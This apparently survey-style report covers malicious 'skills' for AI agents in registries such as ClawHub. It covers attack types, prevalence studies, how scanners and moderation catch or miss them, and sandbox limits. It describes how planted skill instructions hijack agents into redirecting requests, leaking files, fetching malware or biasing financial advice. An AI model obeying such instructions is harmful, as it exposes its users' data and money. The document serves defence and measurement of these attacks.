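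Six skills fitted neither type and attacked the software around the model. One redirected every request meant for Claude to a server the attacker controlled, which could expose all the user's prompts, code and documents. Another monitored each action the agent took and sent the results to outside servers.

In Snyk's study, all 76 of the malicious skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed on ClawHub contained signs of malicious code, and 91 percent also used prompt injection. This doesn't necessarily contradict the division into two types, because Snyk's definition of prompt injection covers any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose, while Liu and colleagues' second technique covers only attempts to override the agent's rules. A skill with false setup instructions could count as prompt injection in Snyk's study and as data theft in Liu and colleagues'. Snyk also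 confirmed only skills its own scanner had flagged, so it would have missed any type of attack the scanner couldn't detect.

### Compared with malicious software packages

Many of these methods are familiar from package catalogues such as npm and PyPI. The connector postmark-mcp was itself an npm package, and would have copied email even if an ordinary program had used it. Like skills, a package's installation script often runs with the user's privileges. The attacker in the Paperclip case added such a script on July 30.

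Malicious prose is the bigger change from traditional package registries. Liu and colleagues found 632 security problems in the 157 skills, with 84.2 percent in SKILL.md files and 8.5 percent in executable code. The SKILL.md share includes lines that lead the agent to download a conventional program. Attacks on the agent through its instructions made up a smaller share of the problems, 33.1 percent. These attacks have no close equivalent in npm or PyPI, because a package installer doesn't obey sentences in a package's documentation.

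Prose also makes attacks easier to create. Liu and colleagues compare writing a malicious skill to writing a phishing email, which takes far less technical knowledge than exploiting a software flaw. But prose is less dependable than code. The line of code in postmark-mcp copied every message, whereas a model may not follow a written instruction to do the same. An agent that follows malicious instructions can adapt, however. If a file isn't in the expected folder, a simple script may fail, but an agent can look for it elsewhere.

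The two financial schemes are even less like ordinary malware. A malicious package usually takes something from the computer it runs on, but money-radar exploited the user's trust in her agent's advice, and letssendit could harm people who had no connection to the skill. A scanner that looks for file theft or known malware would find little in either.

The Paperclip attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI in July 2026. Defenders identified the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, while the skills remained available for 22 days after they became malicious. This is a rough comparison based on one attacker. The packages may also have been easier to recognise because they contained the password-stealing code themselves, while the skills contained instructions for downloading it.

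## How common malicious skills are

Researchers who reviewed suspicious cases by hand in three large collections of skills confirmed that 0.1 to 0.3 percent of all the skills were malicious. Other published figures are far higher. For example, Holzbauer and colleagues found in March 2026 that ClawHub's own scanners had marked 46.8 percent of its skills as suspicious. The figures differ mainly because the studies count different things, but also because they cover different registries at different dates.

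### Flagged, vulnerable and malicious

A scanner might flag Rosa's send-receipts skill for reading a secret key, even if the skill is harmless and needs the key to log in to the mail service. The skill would be vulnerable if it obeyed any instruction it found in a receipt, because a stranger could then hijack the agent by emailing a fake receipt. It would be malicious only if Rosa had built it to harm someone, for example by secretly sending herself a copy of every receipt.

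A skill's intent is hard to judge from its files. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) sorts skills by intent and potential harm. It calls a skill malicious if the skill's design shows an intent to compromise the user, whether or not it could do damage. A skill with an honest purpose is risky if it could still cause harm and benign if it shows no harmful behaviour. A skill is suspicious if its intent can't be determined, for instance because it contains unexplained hidden instructions.

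They applied this test to the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, and judged 95 malicious, 34 benign and 28 risky or suspicious. Liu and colleagues had looked for behaviour such as collecting passwords or running downloaded code, together with signs that it was deliberate. They point out that the registries removed all 157 skills after hearing from them, but this is weak evidence of malice, because a registry loses little by removing a skill that a security researcher has reported.

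Studies also differ in how they classify openly offensive software. Security professionals use hacking tools to test their own systems, and some people publish such tools as skills. Pandey and colleagues counted these skills as threats, and they made up about a third of the listings with any sign of threat. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) put them in a separate category unless they attacked the user or the agent.

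### Skills that scanners flag

Of the three registries that Holzbauer and colleagues compared, ClawHub had the highest share of skills flagged by scanners. The share was 23 percent on skills.sh and 6 percent on SkillsDirectory. Each registry used different scanners, which often disagree about the same skill, so these figures don't show which registries are more dangerous.

The measured rate also depends on whether one counts skills or repositories. In a closer analysis of skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues found that 19 percent of the skills had been flagged by at least one scanner, but 46 percent of the repositories contained a flagged skill. A repository with many skills has more chances to contain one.

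Many flags are warnings about what a skill could do. Koc and colleagues report that, as of May 31, 2026, ClawHub's automated review had labelled 25,504 of 67,453 skills (37.8 percent) suspicious and 206 (0.3 percent) malicious. They say they are not estimating how many skills are malicious. Three weeks later, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that one of the registry's scanners, which uses a language model, had labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. A headline could make more than a third of the registry look dangerous by counting both labels, or make it look almost clean by counting only the skills labelled malicious.

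Holzbauer and colleagues examined the projects that flagged skills came from to find out how many flags pointed to real danger. A skill that reads passwords may look alarming on its own but make sense in a password manager's repository. They started with 8,153 cases, each a skill in a particular repository, that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model check had rated high-risk. They left out ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub repository to examine, drew 3,000 cases at random, and could copy the repositories for 2,887 of them. A language model then compared each skill with its project's documentation and code.

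Only 15 of the 2,887 flagged cases, or 0.52 percent, stayed suspicious. Even if the same rate held for all 8,153 flagged cases, only about 42 would be suspicious, in a collection of 238,180 skills.

The method could miss many malicious skills. The model read only excerpts from each project, and a skill stayed suspicious only if its repository also looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in a reputable project could go undetected. Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged them all benign, but a sample that small can't rule out that as many as 15 percent of the flagged repositories were malicious.

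### Skills with vulnerabilities

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covered 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp, two sites that index skills from GitHub. Using rules and a language model, it found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 percent of them, and 5.2 percent had a high-severity finding. Liu and colleagues object that the 26.1 percent figure doesn't separate malice from developers' mistakes.

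Liu and colleagues studied the same two registries a month later, when the collection had tripled in size, so some of the fall from 5.2 percent to their 0.16 percent could be dilution. But 5.2 percent of the earlier collection is about 1,600 skills, ten times as many as they confirmed in the larger one. Most of the difference must therefore come from how the studies defined and checked for malicious skills.

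The earlier study may also have missed malicious skills that had already been removed, because it excluded 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, 17.3 percent of those it first collected.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted both flaws and malice in their audit of 3,984 skills. Their scanner found a critical issue in 534 skills, or 13.4 percent. A skill counted as critical if any of three detectors reported it:

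- The detector for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9 percent of ClawHub's skills.
- The detector for malicious code flagged 5.3 percent.
- The detector for prompt injection flagged 2.6 percent.

The most common of these is also the weakest sign of malice, because a link to a program from an unfamiliar GitHub user can trigger it. With less serious issues included, such as careless handling of passwords or reading public web pages, the total was 1,467 skills, or 36.8 percent.

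The researchers confirmed by hand that 76 skills, or 1.9 percent of the sample, were malicious. They didn't have time to review every flagged skill, so 76 is a minimum. Copies that an attacker republished under another name count as separate skills.

### Skills confirmed as malicious

Liu and colleagues began with 98,380 skills and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. They searched the skills for 14 patterns associated with attacks, using fixed rules for code and adding a language model for written instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
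2. They test-ran the candidates for up to 60 seconds each, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address.
3. Two researchers examined those 762 by hand and confirmed 157, or 0.16 percent of the collection.

Most of the 605 that they rejected in the last step were honest tools with sensitive functions, such as password managers.

The study could miss malicious skills at every step. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were never run in the test environment. To check the later steps, the researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates that they hadn't confirmed as malicious. About 2 percent of those reviewed were attacks that needed more than one session to unfold, which suggests that the study missed about 80 such attacks among the 4,130. Another 93 percent contained dormant code that the short test hadn't triggered.

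Liu and colleagues don't establish how much of that dormant code would have done harm. The share of malicious skills rises to about 0.24 percent if none of it would have, and to about 4 percent if all of it would have.

Stricter labeling lowers the share to 0.10 percent, counting only the 95 skills that Yang and colleagues upheld as malicious. One publisher released 85 of the original 157 skills, and without those 85 the original share would be 0.07 percent.

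Two later studies reached similar results with different detectors. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of 150,108 skills from seven registries. The detector flagged 620, and manual review confirmed that 400 were malicious, or 0.27 percent of all skills scanned. The count excludes any malicious skills the detector missed.

In June 2026, Etteib and colleagues reported a scan of 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh. Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills:

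| Judgement | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious, with the purpose hidden | 82 |
| Openly malicious | 49 |
| Offensive or dual-use tools | 80 |
| False alarms | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

The 131 malicious skills made up 0.10 percent of the collection. If all the disputed ones were malicious too, the share would be 0.19 percent. Some of the openly malicious skills had words such as "stealer" in their titles, and few people would install these by accident.

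The researchers designed their detector to find malicious instructions, so it could miss an attack in a separate script. For the scan, they set a strict threshold to limit false alarms, because people had to review the results. At that threshold, the detector caught only 11 of 21 planted attacks in a laboratory test.

Audits of ClawHub in early 2026 found higher rates. *ClawdPwned*, an audit for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, classed 49 of 2,556 skills, or 1.9 percent, as likely malicious. One of its examples is a shopping skill that collects full credit card details and makes purchases, which could be theft or the service the skill offers. The malicious skills in Koi's first count, in February, made up 12 percent of those then on ClawHub, and nearly all came from the ClawHavoc campaign. In a registry that small, one attacker who uploads many skills can raise the rate several-fold.

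Pandey and colleagues also report a rate well above those of the three large collections, but they rely on a language model's scores. Their scanner labeled 206 skills malicious and 132 suspicious, together 5.4 percent of the sample. People read 140 of the skills labeled benign and found no threats, so the scanner probably missed few. The researchers hadn't finished reviewing the flagged skills and don't report how many were actually malicious. When they rescanned 89 skills, the label stayed the same 84 percent of the time.

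The table lists the main results in date order. For some studies, the date is that of publication.

| Date | Source | Sample | What it counts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp | Vulnerable | Rules and a language model | 26.1% |
| Jan 2026 | Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from the same registries | Malicious | Scan, test run and manual review | 157 (0.16%) |
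| Feb 2026 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, mainly from ClawHub | Critical issue; malicious | Scan; manual review of some flags | 534 (13.4%); 76 (1.9%) |
| Early 2026 | *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 skills from ClawHub | Likely malicious | Audit against a standard list of risks | 49 (1.9%) |
| Mar 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub's listings | Flagged | The registry's own scanners | 46.8% |
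| Mar 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged cases, none from ClawHub | Still suspicious in context | Language model reads the surrounding project | 15 (0.52% of flagged cases) |
| Mar 2026 | *MalSkills* | 150,108 skills from seven registries | Malicious | Scan and manual review | 400 (0.27%) |
| May 2026 | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 skills from ClawHub | Labelled suspicious; labelled malicious | Automated review | 25,504 (37.8%); 206 (0.3%) |
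| June 2026 | Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 skills from three registries | Malicious | Scan of the text and manual review | 131 (0.10%) |
| July–Aug 2026 | Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp | Judged malicious or suspicious | Language model reads the files | 338 (5.4%) |

### Why most flagged skills are harmless

Malicious skills are so rare that even a fairly accurate scanner flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose that 200 of a registry's 100,000 skills are malicious. Its scanner catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The share of flagged skills that are malicious is then:

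$$\frac{0.90 \times 200}{0.90 \times 200 + 0.05 \times 99{,}800} = \frac{180}{180 + 4{,}990} = \frac{180}{5{,}170} \approx 3.5\%$$

The scanner flags 5,170 skills, but 4,990 of them are harmless. Reporting all 5,170 as malicious would give about 26 times the true number. The proportions were similar in Liu and colleagues' study, where the first step flagged 4.4 percent of the skills and the later steps confirmed 3.7 percent of those as malicious.

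The scanner in the example is still useful. A flagged skill is about 17 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. Only 20 of the 94,830 skills that pass are malicious, or about one in 4,700.

The same scanner would look much better in a test where half the skills were malicious, because about 95 percent of its flags would be correct. *MalSkills* showed this effect when it moved from a balanced test to real registries, where 220 of its 620 flags were wrong.

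Real scanners have similar error rates. Yang and colleagues tested six on labelled skills. The best scanner overall missed 7.0 percent of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3 percent of the benign ones. In the example registry, about 2.9 percent of its flags would be correct. Another scanner, which a public registry uses, missed only 4.9 percent of the malicious skills but flagged 17.8 percent of the benign ones. It would flag almost 18,000 skills in the example registry, and about 1 percent of those would be malicious. These projections are rough because the test skills weren't a random sample from a registry, and some of the benign ones had earlier been mistaken for malicious.

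A small test can also make false positives seem rarer than they are. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical detectors flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, which would mean roughly 3,000 false positives in a registry of 100,000 skills. Popular skills may also be easier to recognise as harmless than obscure ones.

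### Security companies' figures

Snyk (2026), the company behind that audit, claimed "Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads" in the headline of its blog post announcing the results. The technical report doesn't support either claim. The detector for prompt injection flagged 2.6 percent of ClawHub's skills. The 1,467 skills were those with any security issue, and the researchers had confirmed 76 skills as malicious. Snyk also wrote in the blog post that 10.9 percent of ClawHub skills had exposed passwords or keys, but the figure in the technical report is 0.7 percent.

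The same post recommends the company's free scanner and advertises its other security products. A company that sells protection benefits when the threat looks large, and defining the threat broadly makes it look larger. This doesn't discredit the 76 confirmed cases, some of which the researchers described in detail and listed by address so that others could check them.

Other researchers also have a stake in their results. Koc and colleagues work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and for NVIDIA, which supplies one of ClawHub's scanners. University researchers who have built a detector have a reason to show that it finds threats other detectors miss. Published definitions, manual review and independent relabelling make these results easier to trust. Liu and colleagues released their data, which let Yang and colleagues challenge the labels.

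### Listings and installs

All these rates are shares of the skills listed in a catalogue. They don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious one, because a few skills account for a large share of the downloads.

Xiong and Zhang recorded 62.3 million downloads across the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June 2026. The most popular tenth of skills had 46.9 percent of the downloads, and the least popular half had 18.8 percent. The median skill had 515 downloads.

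If 1 percent of those listings were malicious, the number of malicious downloads could vary more than tenfold depending on how popular the malicious listings were. They would account for about 0.4 percent of all downloads if they had the average number of downloads for the least popular half of listings, and 4.7 percent if they had the average for the most popular tenth.

Evidence that popular skills are safer is mixed. On ClawHub, Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 4.6 percent of the skills in their lowest download group and 2.0 percent in their highest. On skillsmp, where they used GitHub stars to measure popularity, they found no clear trend. They excluded the most popular skills on both sites. Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners on skills.sh had flagged 16 percent of the skills with more than 1,000 installs, compared with 19 percent overall.

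Snyk's scanner found no critical issues in the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. The company later wrote on its blog that a skill readers had installed in the past month had a 13 percent chance of containing a critical flaw, but that would follow only if people chose skills at random from the listings.

Copies also inflate counts of malicious listings. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for malicious-skill detectors, includes 703 malicious skills from public registries. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, which left 193 skills, and upheld the malicious label for 148 of them. Each copy gives an attacker another chance to appear in search results, but the copies all contain the same attack, and a scanner that recognises one may recognise them all.

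Download counts can't establish how many people these skills reach, as with the Paperclip installs. In a catalogue snapshot, a malicious skill that a registry removes within an hour also counts the same as one that stays up for months.

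## How registries screen and remove skills

Registries differ widely in how much they check. skills.sh shows audits by three security companies, Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket, whose scanners run on the companies' own servers. Yang and colleagues found no scanner on skillsmp or skills.rest. ClawHub publishes its scan results and much of its screening software, so outsiders can examine its process more closely than those of the other registries.

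### ClawHub's process in mid-2026

Attackers tried to publish skills containing known malware as soon as ClawHub opened, according to OpenClaw. Unit 42 reports that findings about these early campaigns led ClawHub to work with VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs. ClawHub used it to flag malicious skills and ban their publishers automatically.

An antivirus program may not notice that a skill for summarising log files also sends them to a stranger. ClawHub therefore added checks on what a skill tells an agent to do. By mid-2026 it had combined them in a system called ClawScan:

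1. A publisher uploads a new version, and ClawHub keeps it out of the catalogue while the checks run.
2. Three scanners examine it: VirusTotal, ClawHub's own static analysis, and SkillSpector, which the chip company NVIDIA developed.
3. OpenAI's Codex agent, using the model GPT-5.5, reviews the scanners' results along with the skill's origin and moderation history. It labels the version clean, suspicious or malicious.
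4. ClawHub attaches a skill card, which lists who published the skill, where it came from, what it can do and what ClawScan found. ClawHub verifies these details instead of copying the publisher's description.
5. ClawHub would then sign the release, but in May 2026 this step was still a proposal.

A digital signature would let an installer confirm that a skill's files had not changed since ClawHub signed them, but it would not make the verdict more accurate.

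A suspicious verdict doesn't keep a skill out of the catalogue, and SkillSpector's findings don't automatically block one. SkillSpector reported 173 findings for one skill, but ClawScan rated it suspicious, not malicious.

### Changes since then

In July 2026 OpenClaw released the software as open source. Its manual, OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), describes a built-in configuration that matches the one ClawHub uses, so researchers can run the same checks. Anyone who finds a malicious skill on ClawHub can report it privately and propose a change to the configuration. The maintainers test accepted proposals on part of a public benchmark before adopting them.

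ClawHub's scanners have also changed. By November, the registry was publishing results from AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. Yang and colleagues, who collected these results for 83,473 skills, don't list VirusTotal among ClawHub's scanners. OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, an undated user guide, still lists it, so it is unclear how much VirusTotal now contributes. Neither OpenClaw document mentions signing.

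According to the guide, users see two ratings. The audit status, usually Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, is meant to help them decide how to react. The risk level describes how much power the skill has when it works as intended. A skill that publishes social media posts might get Review and a medium risk level, because it does what its description promises but can act on the user's account. Pass means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, but OpenClaw warns that a Pass is not a guarantee.

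### What each scanner inspects

Rosa's send-receipts skill reads a secret key and sends data to a mail service, so it would look different to each of the three original scanners.

VirusTotal collects results from about seventy antivirus engines and checks web addresses against lists of known bad sites. If Rosa bundled a common password stealer with her skill, VirusTotal would probably detect it. It would be much less likely to detect a sentence telling the agent to send her a copy of every receipt.

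Static analysis searches text and code for risky patterns without running anything. Its most common findings in ClawHub's catalogue were code that runs other programs in a dangerous way, code that reads credentials from the environment, and keys or passwords left in the files.

NVIDIA's SkillSpector also scans skills for 64 listed patterns. It can then use a language model to interpret the instructions and check whether they match the skill's stated purpose. A critical finding adds 50 points to the skill's score, a high-severity one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5. If the skill includes executable scripts, the scanner multiplies the total by 1.3.

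Suppose that send-receipts includes a script and SkillSpector reports three findings: reading a credential (high), sending data to an outside address (medium), and a permission with a wildcard, such as Rosa's `Bash(python *)` (medium). Its score would be:

$$1.3 \times (25 + 10 + 10) = 58.5$$

SkillSpector recommends "do not install" for any skill that scores above 50, so a legitimate skill could fail because of ordinary features. The language model is supposed to discard findings based on such features, but SkillSpector still recommended against installing 45.8 percent of the ClawHub skills whose reports Yang and colleagues collected.

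### How often the scanners agree

In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc and colleagues also compared the original three scanners across their 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them. All three flagged only 468, or 0.69 percent of the catalogue. For each pair, the researchers divided the number of skills that both scanners had flagged by the number that either had flagged:

| Pair | Flagged by both | Flagged by either | Overlap |
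|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 9,073 | 6.5% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 34,795 | 9.4% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 33,779 | 10.4% |

One scanner accounted for 81.9 percent of the flagged skills. Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different risks and that a registry using only one would miss those the others find.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because SkillSpector flagged nearly half the catalogue. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills and SkillSpector flagged 32,856, so their overlap would have been only 15.9 percent even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did. SkillSpector also produced 26,527 of the 29,153 flags raised by only one scanner.

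The comparison between VirusTotal and static analysis is more informative because they flagged similar numbers of skills. Both flagged 586 of the same skills, compared with about 340 expected by chance. No pair scored above 0.082 on a measure of agreement where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Low agreement between the scanners doesn't show which one is right. If malicious skills are as rare as the manual reviews suggest, most of the flags raised only by SkillSpector must be on non-malicious skills.

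### Why the registry's labels can't settle it

VirusTotal flagged 72.8 percent of the 206 skills that ClawScan labelled malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 6.8 percent. Koc and colleagues attribute the difference to what the scanners inspect. Antivirus engines check bundled files, where known malware is usually found, while SkillSpector concentrates on instructions and permissions.

Missing data explains much of the difference, however. SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills, and the 6.8 percent figure counts these as misses. It flagged all 14 of the others. Koc and colleagues report the missing results but don't explain them.

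The labels are ClawHub's automated verdicts, nearly all of them from GPT-5.5. They are a poor standard for judging the scanners because the model received the scanners' results before deciding. If VirusTotal wrongly reported malware and the model accepted that result, the study would count the false alarm as a correct detection. SkillSpector and ClawScan can also make the same mistake independently, since both use language models. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, which is one reason they also study how often the scanners disagree with each other, a comparison that doesn't depend on the verdicts.

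For 50 of the malicious skills, no scanner had raised a flag, and the model relied on other information, such as the skill's origin and moderation history. The malicious label also covers some skills that break ClawHub's rules without harming the person who installs them. One such skill openly promotes ways for automated browsers to get past websites' bot checks.

ClawScan can label a skill suspicious even when its publisher is trusted. It did so with a skill for controlling Roku televisions, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill was genuine, but it did not make clear that it could also accept commands through the messaging service Telegram, or clearly limit who could send them.

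Koc and colleagues suggest having people review the disputed skills. Human reviewers had already confirmed some of the malicious ones, but the first release of the data doesn't include their labels.

### Tests on skills with known behaviour

*MalSkillBench* tests scanners on skills built to be malicious, so that it does not depend on a registry's verdicts. The researchers used a language model to generate 3,757 skills with different kinds of attack, then ran each one with a coding agent in an isolated environment. Monitoring software recorded which files the agent opened, which programs it started and which computers it contacted. The researchers kept the 3,214 skills whose intended behaviour they could confirm.

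The evidence is strongest for attacks in code, which leave traces such as a connection to a particular server. Attacks that only change an agent's answers leave no such trace, so a second language model judged whether they had worked. That model also accepted cases in which the agent recognised the attack and refused.

The benchmark adds 703 malicious skills from public sources, which two researchers reviewed by hand, and 27 samples from scanners' own test suites. For comparison, it uses 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills as harmless examples. These are some of its results:

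| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 |

VirusTotal did far better on the 703 skills from public sources, catching 87.9 percent. Most of these skills delivered conventional malware, often through a fake requirement like those in the ClawHavoc campaign, and VirusTotal caught 99.3 percent of the ones that did. It caught only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials (9.1 percent). These results support Koc and colleagues' account of what VirusTotal is good at, and they don't depend on ClawHub's verdicts.

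VirusTotal's four false positives may make it look more precise than it is. The harmless skills in the sample had already passed ClawHub's screening, which used VirusTotal, so the sample may be missing some harmless skills that VirusTotal would have flagged.

*MalSkillBench* paired scanners for software packages with defences against prompt injection, but combining their results by a simple vote didn't solve the problem. When one warning was enough to flag a skill, some pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged nearly every harmless one. When both tools had to agree, the pairs with almost no false positives caught at most 5 percent of the malicious skills. Neither kind of tool checks whether a skill's code and instructions fit its stated task. ClawScan's final reviewer can consider that, but *MalSkillBench* didn't test ClawScan as a whole.

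Yang and colleagues tested scanners used by ClawHub on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven sets. ClawHub's static engine flagged no harmless skills but caught only 7.4 percent of the malicious ones. The results of SkillSpector, another of the scanners, depended on its language model. With GPT-5.4, it caught 94.2 percent of the malicious skills and flagged 22.2 percent of the harmless ones. With Qwen3.6, a smaller model that the researchers ran themselves, it caught 68.7 percent and flagged 7.0 percent.

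Detection rates depend on both the benchmark and the model. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) introduced SkillTrustBench, which ClawHub's maintainers use, and reported that AI-Infra-Guard caught nearly every malicious skill in it when paired with the strongest models. In Yang and colleagues' tests, which used other models and a wider mix of skills, AI-Infra-Guard caught 80 to 88 percent. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combines 13 public sources, found that existing scanners reduced false positives only by missing many more malicious skills.

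### Why scanners make mistakes

Yang and colleagues traced many of the errors by hand. The most common cause of false positives was access to credentials or local data, which accounted for 36 percent of the findings they reviewed. One scanner blocked a phone-call service's skill because it sent its API key to the company that issued the key, which is how the skill logs in.

When scanners that use language models missed an attack, they had often detected the harmful part but rated it too minor to block. AI-Infra-Guard, for example, detected instructions to bias company valuations in a financial skill but classified them as only a compliance issue. Better instructions to the model can reduce false alarms. In one test with GPT-5.4, skill-vetter, a community scanner, wrongly flagged about 66 of 150 harmless skills with its original prompt and 9 after researchers revised it.

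A scanner can also reach a different verdict when it repeats the same scan. The researchers used Qwen3.6 to run the scanners three times on the skills that Liu and colleagues had originally classed as malicious. SkillSpector gave inconsistent verdicts on 57.4 percent of them and AI-Infra-Guard on 64.3 percent. These were difficult cases, and the scanners were usually more consistent on other sets.

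A scanner can gather better evidence by running a skill and watching what it does. *SkillSentry* (2026) tests skills this way and caught 96.1 percent of the harmful skills on SkillTrustBench. Cisco's scanner with a language model caught about the same share, but it also flagged 53.7 percent of the harmless skills. *SkillSentry* reports that its method rarely rejected harmless ones. But running skills takes more time and computing power, and a test can miss behaviour that appears only under particular conditions.

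Registries can also use software to choose which skills people review. *SkillScreen* (2026) scores each skill's written instructions and sends high-scoring skills to human reviewers. It doesn't cover attacks that appear only in bundled code.

### What a verdict at publication can't cover

Some malicious skills have passed registries' automated screening. Even a perfect check of the submitted files couldn't rule out later harm, because some skills, like Moltbook's, fetch instructions from a website that can change. When the website changes, the skill's own files stay the same, so ClawHub has no new release to check and a signature would still be valid. A scanner can flag that the skill depends on an outside page, but it can't check what that page will contain in the future.

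Repeated scans can catch some threats that were missed at first, because an antivirus engine may now recognise a file that it didn't know when ClawHub accepted it. But rescanning the files won't reveal a change on an outside website unless the scanner also visits the page, and the website's owner could change the page again after that visit.

Repeated scans also cost money. At the prices Yang and colleagues calculated for GPT-5.4, one scan of the 85,130 ClawHub skills they collected would cost about $61,000 with SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard. The same scan would cost less than $700 using Qwen3.6, but the error rates would differ.

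### Withdrawing a version, removing a skill and banning an account

When a registry finds a malicious release, it has to decide how much to remove. Tessl's *ClawHub Moderation*, a copy of ClawHub's staff guide from August 2026, gives moderators separate commands for different cases:

| Action | What happens | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a version | The version disappears permanently. "Latest" points to a safe earlier version if there is one; otherwise the skill stays hidden. | An honest skill has one bad release |
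| Hide or delete a skill | Users can no longer find or install any version of it | The whole skill is malicious |
| Ban an account | The account loses its access tokens, and ClawHub hides all its skills | The publisher is trying to harm users |

If a thief uses a publisher's stolen token to release a malicious update, ClawHub can withdraw that version and leave the earlier ones available. The publisher also needs to cancel the token, or the thief can publish again. Banning the publisher would stop the thief, but it would also hide all of the publisher's other skills.

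Automatic bans make a scanner's mistakes more harmful, since one false positive could remove everything a publisher has made. The staff guide includes a command for correcting mistaken bans. When an administrator lifts a ban, the skills it hid become visible again, but the publisher's old tokens stay cancelled.

The staff guide is itself a skill, and Tessl's page shows a high risk rating for it from Snyk, with advice to review it before use. The warning is sensible for a tool that can delete skills and ban users, but it isn't evidence of malice.

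Removal is less complete on a registry that only links to files hosted elsewhere. If skills.sh removes a listing, people can still install the skill from its GitHub address until GitHub or the owner takes it down. In the Paperclip case, Vercel and GitHub both acted.

### Telling people who already installed it

When ClawHub removes a skill, copies remain on users' computers, and their agents can keep following its instructions. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes emails that tell publishers when a scanner finds one of their versions malicious, but it doesn't mention any message to people who installed that version.

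After staff permanently delete a skill, its page returns "not found", as it might for a mistyped name. A user can no longer tell from the page whether the publisher withdrew the skill for ordinary reasons or staff removed it for stealing passwords.

Host programs could regularly check installed skills against a public list of withdrawn versions. The list would need to include hashes so that the program could recognise a skill even if the user had renamed its folder, and it would have to stay available after the registry deleted the skill's files.

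A useful warning would explain what the skill could have done, because uninstalling it may not be enough. The user may need to replace passwords and keys, cancel access tokens, and look for other programs that the skill installed.

### Mistaken removals and abuse of reports

Publishers can challenge ClawHub's decisions. If ClawHub blocks a version as malicious, the publisher can download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. Owners who believe ClawHub wrongly flagged or held a skill can request another scan and may be able to appeal, according to OpenClaw. Banned users have a separate appeal form.

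Rescanning a skill is a weak form of appeal if the verdict can change by chance. A publisher might get a harmless skill restored without learning why it was flagged, or have it flagged again after changing nothing. A person needs to look at the evidence in disputed cases.

Any signed-in ClawHub user can report a skill. Reports can reveal problems that a scanner is likely to miss, such as a shopping skill that always recommends its publisher's products. But people can also use reports to attack a competitor. ClawHub used to hide a skill automatically once more than three users had reported it, so four people acting together, or one person with four accounts, could hide a legitimate skill until a moderator restored it.

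OpenClaw's current guide doesn't mention an automatic threshold for hiding reported skills, and it warns that abusing reports can lead to action against an account. Moderators can review a report before deciding whether to hide the skill. This protects honest publishers from coordinated complaints, but a malicious skill may stay available until moderators review the reports.

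## How to limit what a running skill can do

A bad skill does less damage when it has fewer permissions. If the tenant's agent can open only one folder and contact only her mail service, a malicious receipts skill can't send her tax records to a stranger's server, even if every scanner missed it. The same limits reduce the harm from bugs in legitimate skills.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model to an untrusted user of a shared computer. An operating system doesn't rely on its users' good judgement to protect other people's files, and the paper argues that a host program shouldn't rely on the model's judgement. A standing instruction such as "never share private files" is weak protection because text the model reads later can override it, so software outside the model has to enforce the limit.

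### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox limits a program to the files it needs. For the receipts skill, the sandbox could contain only one folder of receipts and the skill's own scripts. A script running there couldn't find passwords saved elsewhere on the tenant's computer or delete her photos.

A network limit restricts which servers the agent can contact, usually through a list of approved addresses. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* recommends combining it with a file limit. A hijacked agent with no network limit can send out any file it can read, and one with no file limit can escape the sandbox and regain access to the network.

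Even together, these limits don't block every attack. If the mail service is on the approved list, a malicious skill can tell the agent to email the receipts to an attacker. It can also damage any file that the sandbox lets the agent change. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any sandbox with network access can leak data the agent can read.

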